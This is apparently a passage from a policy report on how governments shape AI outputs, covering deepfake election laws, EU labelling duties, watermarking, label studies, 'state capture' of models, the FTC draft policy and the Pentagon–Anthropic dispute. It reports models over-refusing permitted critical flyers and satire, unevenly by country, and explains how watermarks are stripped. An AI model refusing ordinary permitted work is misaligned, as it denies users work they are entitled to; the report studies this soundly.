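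The duty to have a contact is the easiest to defend. Taiwan complained that Xiaohongshu did not answer its letters. But Avdieieva doubts the duty would work, because Meta, Telegram and Google have said their EU representatives will not deal with authorities outside the EU, and no EU mechanism can make them do so. Fines are also hard to collect from foreign companies. Ihor Rozkladai, a media lawyer quoted in Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Telegram in Ukraine*, highly doubts that Telegram will cooperate and thinks the realistic gain is a legal basis for banning it in the public sector.

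If Rozkladai is right, the limit on official use is the most important part of the bill, and a content rule can trigger it. If Facebook left up one post that the regulator wanted removed, the whole state administration and every bank could, in theory, be barred from using Facebook. Avdieieva recommends that failure to remove content no longer trigger the limit. The limit would then depend on ownership and procedural breaches, which is much closer to what Kniazhytskyi says he wants.

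The bill does not provide for blocking Telegram, but parliament may add it. Kniazhytskyi calls the bill a "very soft step" that parliament could strengthen before the second reading, according to Razom UA's *Parliament to consider Telegram* (2026). The committee's chairman, Mykyta Poturaiev, wants warnings, then rising fines, then blocking. He accepts that a block would be partial but expects the app to lose users. Kniazhytskyi, who points to VKontakte's losses after its ban, doubts that Ukraine could technically ban Telegram quickly enough. UNN's *Opposition tries to ban Telegram, following Russian scenario* reports, citing unnamed parliamentary sources, that opposition members plan amendments that would in effect block Telegram.

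Anonymity is the other open question. Kniazhytskyi denies that the bill would unmask users, but his party colleague Iryna Herashchenko called it a bill on "Telegram de-anonymization" when she announced that it might reach the floor in March, according to UNN's *The Rada may consider a bill on Telegram de-anonymization tomorrow*. The ownership duty applies to the platform's owner, not to people who run channels on it, so it would not cover a Belarusian exile in Kyiv with an anonymous channel about arrests in Minsk. But the duty to respond promptly in terrorism and national security cases could expose her if the final text counts handing over a phone number as a response. Belarus calls many of its opponents terrorists, and data collected in Kyiv can leak.

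For chatbots, the duties would need to cover the underlying model, because the public usually knows who owns a large AI company but not which model a smaller service runs on. A rule requiring the Taiwanese firm to name the Chinese model behind its customer service bot would give customers useful information without restricting the bot's answers.

### Election deepfakes in Taiwan and Latvia

In 2023 Taiwan amended its two main election laws to deal with deepfakes, defined as synthetic sound or images that falsely show a person saying or doing something and could make others believe it. A candidate who finds a deepfake of herself on television or online can request a forensic report from the police for a fee. If the police confirm that it is fake, she sends the report to the broadcaster or platform, which has two days to stop showing the deepfake, restrict access to it or take it down. The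 company must also keep a copy of the deepfake and records of who placed it for at least six months. Companies that don't comply face fines. A person who spreads a harmful falsehood to sway an election can go to prison for up to five years, or up to seven if they use a deepfake of a candidate.

The procedure covers only the candidate's own likeness, which is a strength because nobody can use it against a claim about taxes or relations with China. Laboratory testing can settle most of the decision. But the police also have to judge whether viewers would take the recording for real, and an opposition candidate has to make her request to a police force that answers to her opponents' government.

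Two days is quick for laboratory analysis but slow during an election. On 13 January 2024, the day Taiwan voted for president, a recording appeared in which Terry Gou, the founder of the electronics maker Foxconn, seemed to endorse a candidate. Microsoft's threat researchers suspected that the recording was AI-generated and attributed it to a Chinese influence operation. Gou had left the race in November, so he could not use the procedure for candidates, and the two days would have ended after the count anyway. YouTube removed the recording before many people had heard it. In August 2023, journalists received a recording in which the candidate Ko Wen-je seemed to attack his rival Lai Ching-te. The justice ministry's Investigation Bureau examined it and concluded that it was probably fake. The useful responses in these two cases came from a platform applying its own rules and from investigators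 publishing a finding. Taiwan is not known to have fined a platform for missing the two-day limit.

Latvia chose criminal law instead. In autumn 2024 its parliament made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to use deepfake technology to knowingly make or spread false and discrediting information about a party or candidate during a campaign or on polling day. President Edgars Rinkēvičs had proposed the change. Latvia held municipal elections in June 2025 and a parliamentary election in October 2026, but no conviction under the law is widely known. Prosecutors must prove that the accused knew the material was false, and they cannot reach foreign operators.

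The Latvian offence is mainly a content rule, although it names a technology as a conduct rule might, because a court has to decide whether the information is false and whether it discredits somebody. It would cover a fake video of a candidate taking a bribe but not one, made by his own campaign, of him pulling a child from a river, although both deceive voters. A rule that required a label on both would cover the second video, and a judge wouldn't have to decide whether either was discrediting.

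Satire is difficult for either approach. A parody is deliberately false and usually discrediting, so a Latvian court would have to decide whether an obvious joke counts as false information. Taiwan's definition leaves out fakes that nobody would believe, which protects a crude parody better than a skilful one. California's 2024 election law let parodies stay up if they carried a disclosure at least as large as the largest text in the video. Christopher Kohls, who had made a mock campaign advertisement imitating Kamala Harris's voice, sued, and federal judge John Mendez blocked most of the law in October 2024. The notice would have filled the screen on Kohls's video, so requiring it would have been almost the same as banning the video.

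### The EU's marking duties and Taiwan's AI Basic Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets rules for AI outputs and divides the duties between the company that provides an AI system and whoever publishes with it. The provider must tell people that they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. It must also mark synthetic sound, images, video and text so that software can detect their artificial origin, as far as that is technically feasible. The publisher must disclose that a deepfake is artificial, and that text published to inform the public on matters of public interest was written by AI. The publisher's duties do not apply to people acting privately and non-professionally.

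These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, that summer's amending law, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks, so the main chatbots and image generators have been under the full rule for only a few days. Companies that breach the duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It is too early for any enforcement record.

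None of these duties depends on what an answer says about a war or a government, so Article 50 is much closer to a pure conduct rule than the Ukrainian bill is. It also treats satire better than California does. If a work is evidently satirical, artistic or fictional, its publisher must still disclose the deepfake, but only in a way that doesn't spoil the work, such as a line in the closing credits. The word "evidently" is open to dispute, because deadpan satire depends on not being obvious at first.

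Taiwan's AI Basic Act, passed in December 2025, sets principles for the government and contains no penalties for companies. Under one principle, AI outputs should carry suitable disclosure or labels so that people can assess the risks. Ministries have two years to bring other laws into line. The Act also requires the government to prevent AI uses that break existing law, including through misleading or fabricated information. The labelling principle could become an ordinary conduct rule, while the clause on unlawful uses could become a content rule, depending on which existing law a ministry connects it to. Taiwan's failed intermediary bill is an example of what a ministry might ask for.

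### What a mark can prove

A provider can attach a signed record to a file, stating which tool made it, or hide a pattern in the content itself. The record is easy to read, but a screenshot removes it. The hidden pattern, called a watermark, lasts longer. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes a simple version for text. Before the model picks each word, software uses a secret key and the previous word to split the vocabulary into a favoured half and an unfavoured half, then nudges the model towards the favoured half. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can detect it by counting the favoured words.

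About half the words in a person's text should fall in the favoured half by chance. Suppose a model writes 200 words and 140 of them are favoured. A person would reach 140 by chance less than once in a hundred million texts of that length, so the count is very good evidence that a model wrote the text.

Suppose a journalist rewrites half of the words. The 100 that remain still contain about 70 favoured words, and the 100 she writes contain about 50, for a total of about 120. A regulator that treated 120 as proof would wrongly attribute to a machine about 3,000 of every million human texts of that length. Such errors are more common with short texts. If a model writes a 20-word post with 14 favoured words, roughly 6 per cent of human posts of that length would score at least as high.

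A watermark cannot settle who wrote a text that mixes human and AI writing, and the AI Act mostly avoids the question. Providers need not mark the output of tools that only assist with standard editing. A publisher need not disclose AI-written text if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. This second exemption is sensible for news, because a reader who finds an error needs to know who is responsible more than which sentences a machine wrote. But it also allows a state outlet that meets the same conditions to publish AI-written propaganda without a label.

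Watermarking rules are even harder to enforce for open models, because the software that adds the watermark usually runs alongside the model and anyone who downloads a copy can leave it out. In early releases of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, users could switch off the invisible watermark by deleting one line of code. The AI Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover the transparency duties, so the original provider remains responsible. But EU regulators can do little about a foreign influence operation that strips the mark. Researchers have trained watermarks into the weights themselves, although further training can weaken these marks.

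A missing mark is therefore not evidence that material is authentic, and marks will be missing most often from the material the rule was meant to expose. Readers may still treat a missing mark as a sign of authenticity. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found that putting warnings on some false headlines led people to rate the false headlines without warnings as more accurate, which they called the implied truth effect. If the effect also holds for AI labels, labelling every honest company's output would make unmarked fakes more convincing.

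Labelling real images as AI-generated also does harm. In 2024 Meta labelled real photographs "Made with AI" because editing software had left a record of AI use in the files. After complaints it changed the wording to "AI info". Such mistakes are more serious in wartime. In October 2023 Israel published a photograph of the burnt body of a child killed in the Hamas attack, and a free online detector classified it as AI-generated. Hany Farid, an image forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, found no evidence of that, but people who wanted to deny the killing could already cite the detector's result. An error would carry more weight if the law backed the detector's result, so a labelling rule needs to let photographers contest a label quickly by producing the original file.

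Even a correct label shows only where content came from, not whether it is accurate. Real footage of a tank burning in 2014, falsely captioned as Kharkiv this morning, would need no label under the AI Act because it wasn't made with AI. A correct shelter map that a model drew from accurate city data would be marked as synthetic.

### Whether labels change belief

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, ran two experiments with 4,976 British and American participants. Participants gave lower accuracy ratings to headlines labelled as AI-generated and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or AI had written them. The effect was a third as large as the effect of labelling a headline "false". Participants seemed to assume that an AI label meant no human had been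 involved.

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an AI model wrote it, others that a human policy expert did, and the rest nothing. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly 95 per cent of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far their opinions moved, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they would share it. Chen and colleagues had found the same for chatbots that identified themselves as AI.

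The two results are compatible. Readers have to take the fact in a headline on trust, so its origin matters, but they can judge an argument by its reasons, which look just as good once they know that a machine supplied them. The models in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues persuaded mainly by making many claims that a reader could check, so labels should do least to reduce the influence of the most persuasive chatbots.

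Deepfake videos seem to influence viewers even when they believe a warning that the video is fake. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed participants a deepfake of a person confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Some were warned beforehand that the specific video was fake. The warning reduced the video's influence, but many participants still relied on the confession when they judged guilt, including some who said they believed the warning. The three experiments were small, with 673 people in total, and jurors or voters may think harder than paid volunteers. Still, the result is evidence against labelling election deepfakes instead of removing them, at least when they show a candidate doing something shameful.

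The label was hard to miss in all of these experiments. On a phone, it is a small line of text that many people scroll past, so the effect in ordinary use is probably smaller. The machine-readable marks that the AI Act requires may help viewers less than they help platforms and investigators, who can search for them across millions of files and trace a batch of videos to one tool.

Mandatory labels can also reduce trust in a state's own accurate messages. If Ukraine's emergency service used a model to translate an evacuation order into English and the translation carried an AI label, foreign residents would, on Altay and Gilardi's evidence, trust it slightly less even if every word was correct. The EU's exception for text under editorial responsibility would exempt the translation from labelling, whereas a simpler rule requiring a label on anything produced with AI would cover it.

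## State capture of model behaviour

State capture of model behaviour is the most serious form of government influence over AI outputs. It occurs when a government has lasting power over a model's outputs on matters by which the public judges that government, without effective disclosure or review. Readers can learn from a label that a machine wrote a text, but not whether a government influenced it.

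With AI, the worry is that the state controls a private company's product. Economists use "state capture" for the reverse, in which private interests control the state. World Bank researchers popularised the phrase around 2000 to describe companies in former communist countries that paid officials to write laws in their favour. "Media capture", the term economists use when governments silence newspapers, is much closer to the worry about AI.

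In this definition, "lasting" excludes a phone call from an official that a company acts on for a week and then forgets. The subjects are those people use to decide whether their rulers deserve to stay, such as corruption, the economy or the conduct of a war, so control over what a model says about football would not count. "Power" includes a government that could change the answers but has not yet done so. Capture is hard to prove at that stage because there is no changed answer to point to.

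Disclosure is effective only if it reaches the person reading the answer, and review is effective only if the reviewer can reverse the measure. A measure subject to either effective disclosure or effective review does not meet the definition of state capture, because a reader who knows that an order shaped an answer can discount the answer, and a court that can strike down the order can end it. China's chatbot rules meet the definition. The government publishes them, but nobody tells users which answers the rules changed, and no independent court hears complaints.

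### One answer, four possible causes

A chatbot might call an invasion a "special operation", the invader's own name for it, for any of several reasons. A published law may require the phrase, or officials may have privately pressured the company to use it. The developer may have chosen it, perhaps to seem neutral, or it may be the most common phrase in the training data. The user sees the same phrase in every case, but the evidence and the remedy depend on the cause.

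| Cause | Evidence that would show it | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary regulation | A published rule that a company can contest | A court challenge or repeal |
| The developer's own bias | The company's guidelines, system prompt or training instructions | Disclosure, and users who switch to another model |
| Unintended skew in training data | The same slant in models from unrelated companies, often stronger in one language | More independent text in that language |
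| State capture | An order, request or threat that the public did not know of, and answers that changed after it | Disclosure and review of the power itself |

One cause of skew can turn into another. A developer's bias becomes a symptom of capture if the company adopts it to please a minister. Waight and colleagues found that state media make a model's answers more favourable to the state, but officials who script newspapers for human readers may not have thought about models. The skew becomes deliberate once a government learns that publishing more text has this effect and publishes more to achieve it.

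### Bomb instructions, troop positions and the name of a war

A ban on bomb instructions gives a government lasting power over AI answers, and outsiders may find it hard to review if officials sensibly keep the banned details secret. It still isn't capture, because people don't judge a government by whether chatbots explain how to make bombs. A less clear case arises if the filter also refuses a journalist who asks what kind of bomb could have destroyed a block of flats, in order to check the army's account. That is over-blocking, and it would become capture only if officials learned of the fault and made sure it remained.

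A ban on disclosing troop positions covers facts that help the enemy now and may matter to voters later. An air defence battery's current position has little to do with how well the government is performing, but its position on the night a town burned may show that commanders left the town undefended. The ban is therefore ordinary regulation while the battery remains in place, and begins to meet the definition of state capture if it never ends and the model omits the subject without saying so. If the chatbot mentions the order, even a permanent ban stays outside the definition, because readers can ask why it is still in force.

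In February 2022, Russia's media regulator ordered outlets to stop describing the attack on Ukraine as a war or an invasion. An order to use a war's official name protects no military secret, but it directly affects how people judge their government. A democracy might publish a similar rule for chatbots, let companies challenge it in court and let the chatbots mention it. That rule would very probably fail the proportionality test, because the choice of word gives an enemy no advantage, but it would not be capture. The definition of capture rightly doesn't cover every bad law, because open censorship has better remedies. The same rule would be capture if the state forbade chatbots to mention it and the courts never ruled against the government.

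### What the Oversight Board could and could not find out

Proof of capture would usually be in a company's correspondence, which outsiders don't see. The Oversight Board had only the models' answers for its July 2026 study. The ten models it tested refused 14 per cent of requests for flyers and poems criticising permissive governments, compared with 34 per cent for restrictive ones.

The Board chose five places that enforce laws against criticising authority (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). In March 2026 it put seven requests to each model about four targets in each place: a named leader, the leader's office, a governing institution and the government in general. It repeated every request five times and collected 13,524 answers. One request was for a protest flyer, one for a satirical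 limerick, three for a yes-or-no opinion, and two for material that justified or joked about violence.

The gap appeared only with the flyers and limericks. For both groups of countries, models declined to give an opinion 41 per cent of the time and refused nearly all requests about violence. After allowing for differences between models, countries and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal for critical material were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive countries. The plausible range is wide, from 2.8 to 27 times, because the study covered only ten countries.

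The Board wrote every request in English, so a model's weaker Thai or Khmer could not have caused the refusals. It sent the requests from Australia, which ruled out compliance with local law. As a result, the study does not show what a user in Bangkok gets, and it could not detect the effect that Waight and colleagues measured, which appears when people ask in the local language.

Because the Board examined only outputs, it could not identify a cause, but some of its results make certain causes less likely. Taiwan does not prosecute people for ridiculing its president, yet Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5 per cent of the requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5 per cent for the other four permissive countries. Taiwan's laws can't explain those refusals. More likely, the model had learned to treat Taiwan as a sensitive subject regardless of who is asking.

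The models also differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4's refusals rose from 16 per cent for permissive countries to 59 per cent for restrictive ones, and Llama 4 Maverick's from zero to 30 per cent. xAI's Grok 4 Fast wrote everything the Board asked for in both groups. All these companies train on the public web, so the models should have been more alike if that were the only source of refusals. The Board suspects that training data account for the weaker associations, and post-training for the stronger and more consistent ones.

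Caution on the user's behalf is another possible explanation. Among answers that advised against protesting, 57 per cent of the 232 about restrictive governments mentioned risk, compared with 12 per cent of the 145 about permissive ones. A company that did not want its answers to lead to someone's imprisonment in Thailand could produce this pattern without any contact with Thai officials, and that would not be state capture.

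DeepSeek's models come closest to the definition. All 60 opinions that DeepSeek-V3 gave about China's leaders and institutions were favourable, as were 84 per cent of the 56 from DeepSeek-R1. The Chinese government has a known power over these models, the approval system whose likely effects Pan and Xu measured. But both models also gave mostly favourable opinions about Cambodia, whose government has no authority over DeepSeek, so this power does not fully explain their opinions about governments.

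### Consumer law and federal contracts

American officials cannot require approval before a model's release. They have tried to influence models' answers through consumer law, as Missouri's attorney general did in his letters, and more recently through federal policy.

On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that enforces consumer protection law, published a draft titled *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The FTC reasons that consumers expect objective, accurate answers, so a company that distorts its system's answers for an undisclosed ideological purpose may be breaking the law against deceptive business practices. Under the draft, this applies even when a state law required the change. The main example is Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which aims to prevent discrimination. In December 2025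 President Donald Trump had ordered the agency to address state laws that make companies alter truthful outputs.

Honest errors would not normally count as deception. A company could also protect itself by disclosing its aims prominently enough to change what customers expect, but disclosure in the small print would not be enough, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. The law firm Steptoe notes that the draft's list of motives for steering also includes public pressure over sensitive answers and the developer's own policy preferences.

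This is a good argument as far as disclosure goes. Users can't allow for a slant if they don't know somebody put it there. Disclosure also separates open influence from capture. If a state legislature quietly made every chatbot in the country change its answers, people in other states would have reason to want to know.

Critics mostly attack the other half, which makes the FTC a judge of accuracy. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, objects that the agency would hold companies liable for trying to comply with state laws against discrimination. TechFreedom (2026), a think tank on technology law, argues that the FTC has authority only over commercial speech, and that a model's answers often fall outside that category, so the First Amendment protects them much more strongly. The libertarian Cato Institute agrees with the agency that some state laws threaten free speech, but urges it to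 use its own powers with restraint too.

*Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (ZwillGen, 2026) argues that the draft misunderstands how companies build models and what "accurate" means. Post-training steers every model, so there is no unsteered version to distort. Many political questions also have no accurate answer, such as how to rank presidents, though Missouri's attorney general called one such ranking misleading.

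The FTC voted 2–0 to publish the draft. Trump had dismissed the agency's two Democratic members in March 2025. The comment period closed on 31 July 2026. The draft has no legal force, and a final version would only state how the agency interprets existing law. The FTC would still have to persuade a judge in each case.

The government can act faster through purchasing. In July 2025 Trump signed an order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which allows agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A company that breaks these terms and fails to correct the problem may have to pay for removing the model if the agency cancels the contract. In December 2025 the White House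 budget office explained how to write the principles into contracts and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules.

A government may choose its own tools, so bans on DeepSeek in public offices are easy to defend. A tax official who asks a chatbot to summarise a rule does not need the developer's political views. The US order on federal AI purchases also lets a company keep a slant that users can see, which is milder than forbidding it. But the order's examples of ideology, such as critical race theory and "transgenderism", all come from one side of American politics, and a developer that wants federal business could treat them as a list of things to avoid. Because training a separate model for one customer costs money, the change may end up in the version that everyone uses.

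### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic made a version of its chatbot for the government, Claude Gov, with fewer restrictions than the public one. National security agencies had used it since March 2025, but the contract terms still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the ones on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

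The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, from March 2026, opens with Anthropic's position that Claude was not ready for safe use in either role, and the Pentagon's position that it, not a private company, must decide what its tools can safely do.

There are good reasons for the Pentagon's position. Voters can remove the politicians who run the armed forces but have no say over a supplier, and a commander cannot run an operation that depends on how a contractor reads its own terms of use. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government, argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a supplier on which a mission depends kept control over lawful military uses, which leaves the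 armed forces uncertain what they can rely on.

Anthropic made practical as well as moral arguments. It told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible. It also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Its limits were only contractual, because it could neither see how the Pentagon used the model nor enforce the terms by technical means.

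On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions, although the Pentagon could have bought from another company. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced a ban on defence contractors doing business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports.

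The government relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on nearly every claim. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) holds that the government violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech, that it denied the company a hearing, and that the designation violated the statute the government relied on.

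Much of Lin's reasoning concerns the government's failure to explain its measures. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum written after two of the three measures. It backed away from its main argument, that Anthropic could access a deployed model through a back door, and conceded that Claude was not inherently riskier than other AI models. Hegseth had proposed treating the company as essential to national security days before he declared it a threat, and the Pentagon kept negotiating afterwards. The government's remaining argument was a lack of "trust", which it attributed to Anthropic's criticism in the press. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes.

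The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result on 25 September, under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Under that Act, a risk exists if someone may "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a system so as to "deny" or disrupt its operation. Anthropic argued that Congress had meant hostile states and other bad actors. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao disagreed. They read "manipulate" as skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" as declining to grant it, neither of which requires a bad motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the Act at deliberate subversion by deceptive means.

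CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) calls the ruling a troubling precedent because the new definition could cover any supplier whose openly stated contract terms the Pentagon finds too restrictive. CCIA is a technology trade association that filed a brief for Anthropic, but Henderson made the same objection from the bench. The majority's reasons had some merit. At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that Claude was unpredictable and might not do what the government wanted, and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. However, the government designated only one company, even though that worry applies to every large model.

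Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's claim that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not taken up the petition by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that sided with the executive. The exclusion under the 2018 Act stands for now.

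The dispute was about how the military may use a model, not about what the model tells the public, so it isn't capture. The designation may also be narrower in practice than Hegseth's announcement. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the Justice Department told the California court that contractors could keep using Claude for other work. The case still matters for what models tell the public because it may influence other developers. Anthropic presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the measure and called this a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". After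 that ruling, other developers might decide that a chatbot with blunt opinions about the president is not worth the trouble, though nobody has shown that any developer has done so.

### Would security laws make capture permanent?

People who distrust wartime controls on AI fear that models will be changed silently under government pressure, and argue that security laws would make this permanent. The laws would give officials powers on grounds vague enough to cover almost anything. Because there are so few large developers, officials could influence most of the major models with a handful of letters. Users would not notice what had been left out of an answer, and a company that could be ruined by one forbidden answer would remove more than officials asked. If all of this is true, the power would outlast the war that justified it, because nobody would have a decision to contest.

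The Anthropic ruling is good evidence that vague legal grounds get applied more widely over time. Congress passed an Act about sabotage in supply chains, and eight years later two judges applied it to an American company's openly stated contract terms. Defenders of broad wording reply that a parliament can't list threats it has not yet seen, as Latvia's parliament found with the Russian entertainment channels, and that courts can narrow a vague law. Courts do correct vague laws, but usually too late for the people officials first used them against. Israel's Supreme Court narrowed the military censor's powers 44 years after the regulations were issued. Lin's ruling came six months after Trump's order, and another court disagreed with her within weeks.

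Competition may partly offset the risk of having only a few developers. In 2006 Timothy Besley and Andrea Prat published a model of media capture in which a government pays newspapers to keep quiet about a scandal. A paper that prints the story while the others stay silent wins all the readers, so the government must pay each paper the full value of the scoop, and every additional paper raises the total cost. Chatbots compete too, and anyone can download models such as Llama and DeepSeek's. In the Oversight Board's study, a user whom Claude Sonnet 4 refused could have got the flyer from Grok 4 Fast.

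However, the mechanism depends on readers noticing who has the scoop. They notice when a chatbot refuses to answer, so competition should work fairly well against refusals. But when two chatbots summarise a minister's career and one leaves out the bribery trial, the fuller one gains no users, because nobody knows the other is incomplete. A government could then easily get companies to omit such facts, whether there are many companies or few.

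Auditors can answer part of this, since the Board, Pan and Xu, and Waight and colleagues found patterns that no single user could have seen. But an auditor can look only for facts she already knows, so she can't ask about a story that no reporter has broken. Auditors also can't tell from the pattern alone who caused it, which American courts have required plaintiffs to show.

The Anthropic case is evidence against the expectation that firms will censor themselves. The company gave up a contract worth up to $200 million, criticised the Pentagon in public and sued. Firms also have a commercial reason to resist, because they lose customers when their products refuse too much. But firms get the least credit for resisting where capture would happen, in requests the public never sees. A company that fights over published contract terms gets credit from people who agree with it. It would get none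 for keeping a paragraph about the defence minister that an official wanted removed, because nobody would know.

If a democracy repealed all its security laws, others would still decide what the models say. Part of that power would stay with developers, whom nobody elected. In May 2025, Grok suddenly began bringing up South Africa in unrelated conversations, which showed how quickly a change to a system prompt can reach every user. The rest of the power would go to states such as China, because people all over the world download models made there. A Latvian who asks DeepSeek-V3 about the Chinese Communist Party already gets answers from a model subject to Chinese security law.

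Democracies have no neutral default to return to, but it does not follow that the government should take control of model behaviour. A user who dislikes one company's slant can try another company, while a government can impose its preference on all of them at once and punish any that resist. Governments also have the strongest reason to interfere with answers on the subjects by which the public judges them, much as developers do with answers about their own products or owners. A security law can address foreign influence without giving officials a say in those answers, for example by requiring companies to name the model behind a service.

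Enforcing disclosure rules gives the government the same conflict of interest. The FTC's draft policy would, in principle, cover an American company that quietly softened its chatbot's answers about the president to please the White House. But the FTC would have to bring that case, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has said he wants a final policy that advances Donald Trump's goals for American AI.

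## Emergency powers, time limits and outside checks

Officials who enforce a security law also care what the public hears about them, so the law needs limits they cannot drop for convenience. Israel's law on foreign broadcasters, usually called the Al Jazeera law, was originally due to expire after four months, depended on a wartime emergency, and required a judge to review each ban. The Knesset, Israel's parliament, has since extended it to the end of 2027 and removed its link to the emergency.

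### Israel's Al Jazeera law

The Knesset passed the law in April 2024 by 71 votes to 10, six months into the war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Its main target was the Qatari-funded network Al Jazeera. If the prime minister finds that a foreign channel does real harm to state security, the communications minister may, with the cabinet's approval, order television companies to drop it, close its offices, seize its equipment and block its website. Under the original law, a ban lasted up to 45 days, and the minister could renew it. On 5 May the authorities raided the Jerusalem hotel room that Al Jazeera used as an office. A month later, according to Arab News, Judge Shai Yaniv of the Tel Aviv District Court approved the ban retroactively, on evidence that he did not specify.

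The government had a serious security case. Sharon reports in *‘Close connection between Hamas and Al Jazeera,’ Tel Aviv District Court finds* that Yaniv found a close connection between the network and Hamas. Yaniv cited a clip on how to destroy an Israeli tank and concluded that the network had endangered soldiers. In July 2024 a representative of the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, told a Knesset committee that the broadcasts were a real threat but that any restriction had to be balanced and limited, according to The Seventh Eye, an Israeli site that covers the media. Al Jazeera denies encouraging hostilities and calls the accusation a "dangerous and ridiculous lie".

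Some of the later arguments were weaker. The Seventh Eye reported that by February 2025 the security agencies were also arguing that Al Jazeera's portrayal of events might, in certain circumstances, push lone attackers towards terrorism, which is a cautious claim about persuasion. The network's lawyer complained that judges had moved from examining particular broadcasts to examining its relationship with Hamas. The government had also tolerated the danger for a time. Ynetnews' *Closing Al Jazeera in Israel was dropped due to Qatar's help* reports that officials abandoned an earlier plan to close the offices, partly because Qatar was helping to negotiate the release of hostages.

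The Knesset extended the law in July and November 2024 and again in May 2025. On 1 December 2025 it voted to end the wartime emergency, which had been declared separately from the emergency in force since 1948. This would have removed the law's basis, but three weeks later the Knesset amended the law so that it no longer depended on the wartime emergency.

| | April 2024 | December 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
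| Expiry date | 31 July 2024 | 31 December 2027 |
| Needs a wartime emergency | Yes | No |
| Length of each ban | Up to 45 days, renewable | 90 days, renewable |
| Knesset vote | 71–10 | 22–10 |

The law is more accurately described as temporary than permanent, though parliament has renewed it every time it was about to end. The Times of Israel's *Knesset extends authorities' power to ban broadcasts deemed harmful to security* (2025) reports that the Knesset itself called the final version a "temporary provision". Some outlets call the law permanent. JNS's *Knesset advances bill to permanently ban 'Al Jazeera'* describes the bill at its first reading, when its sponsor, Ariel Kallner of the governing Likud party, wanted a standing law with no court approval. The New Arab's *Israel extends law to silence Al Jazeera for two more years* (2025) says the final version is on course to become permanent.

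Reports of the December vote also said that the government no longer needed a court's approval. Judges continued to review the bans in 2026, so the amendment probably lets a ban begin and continue without a judge's prior consent but still allows review afterwards. The prime minister must consult the security agencies first, but needs a favourable opinion from only one of them.

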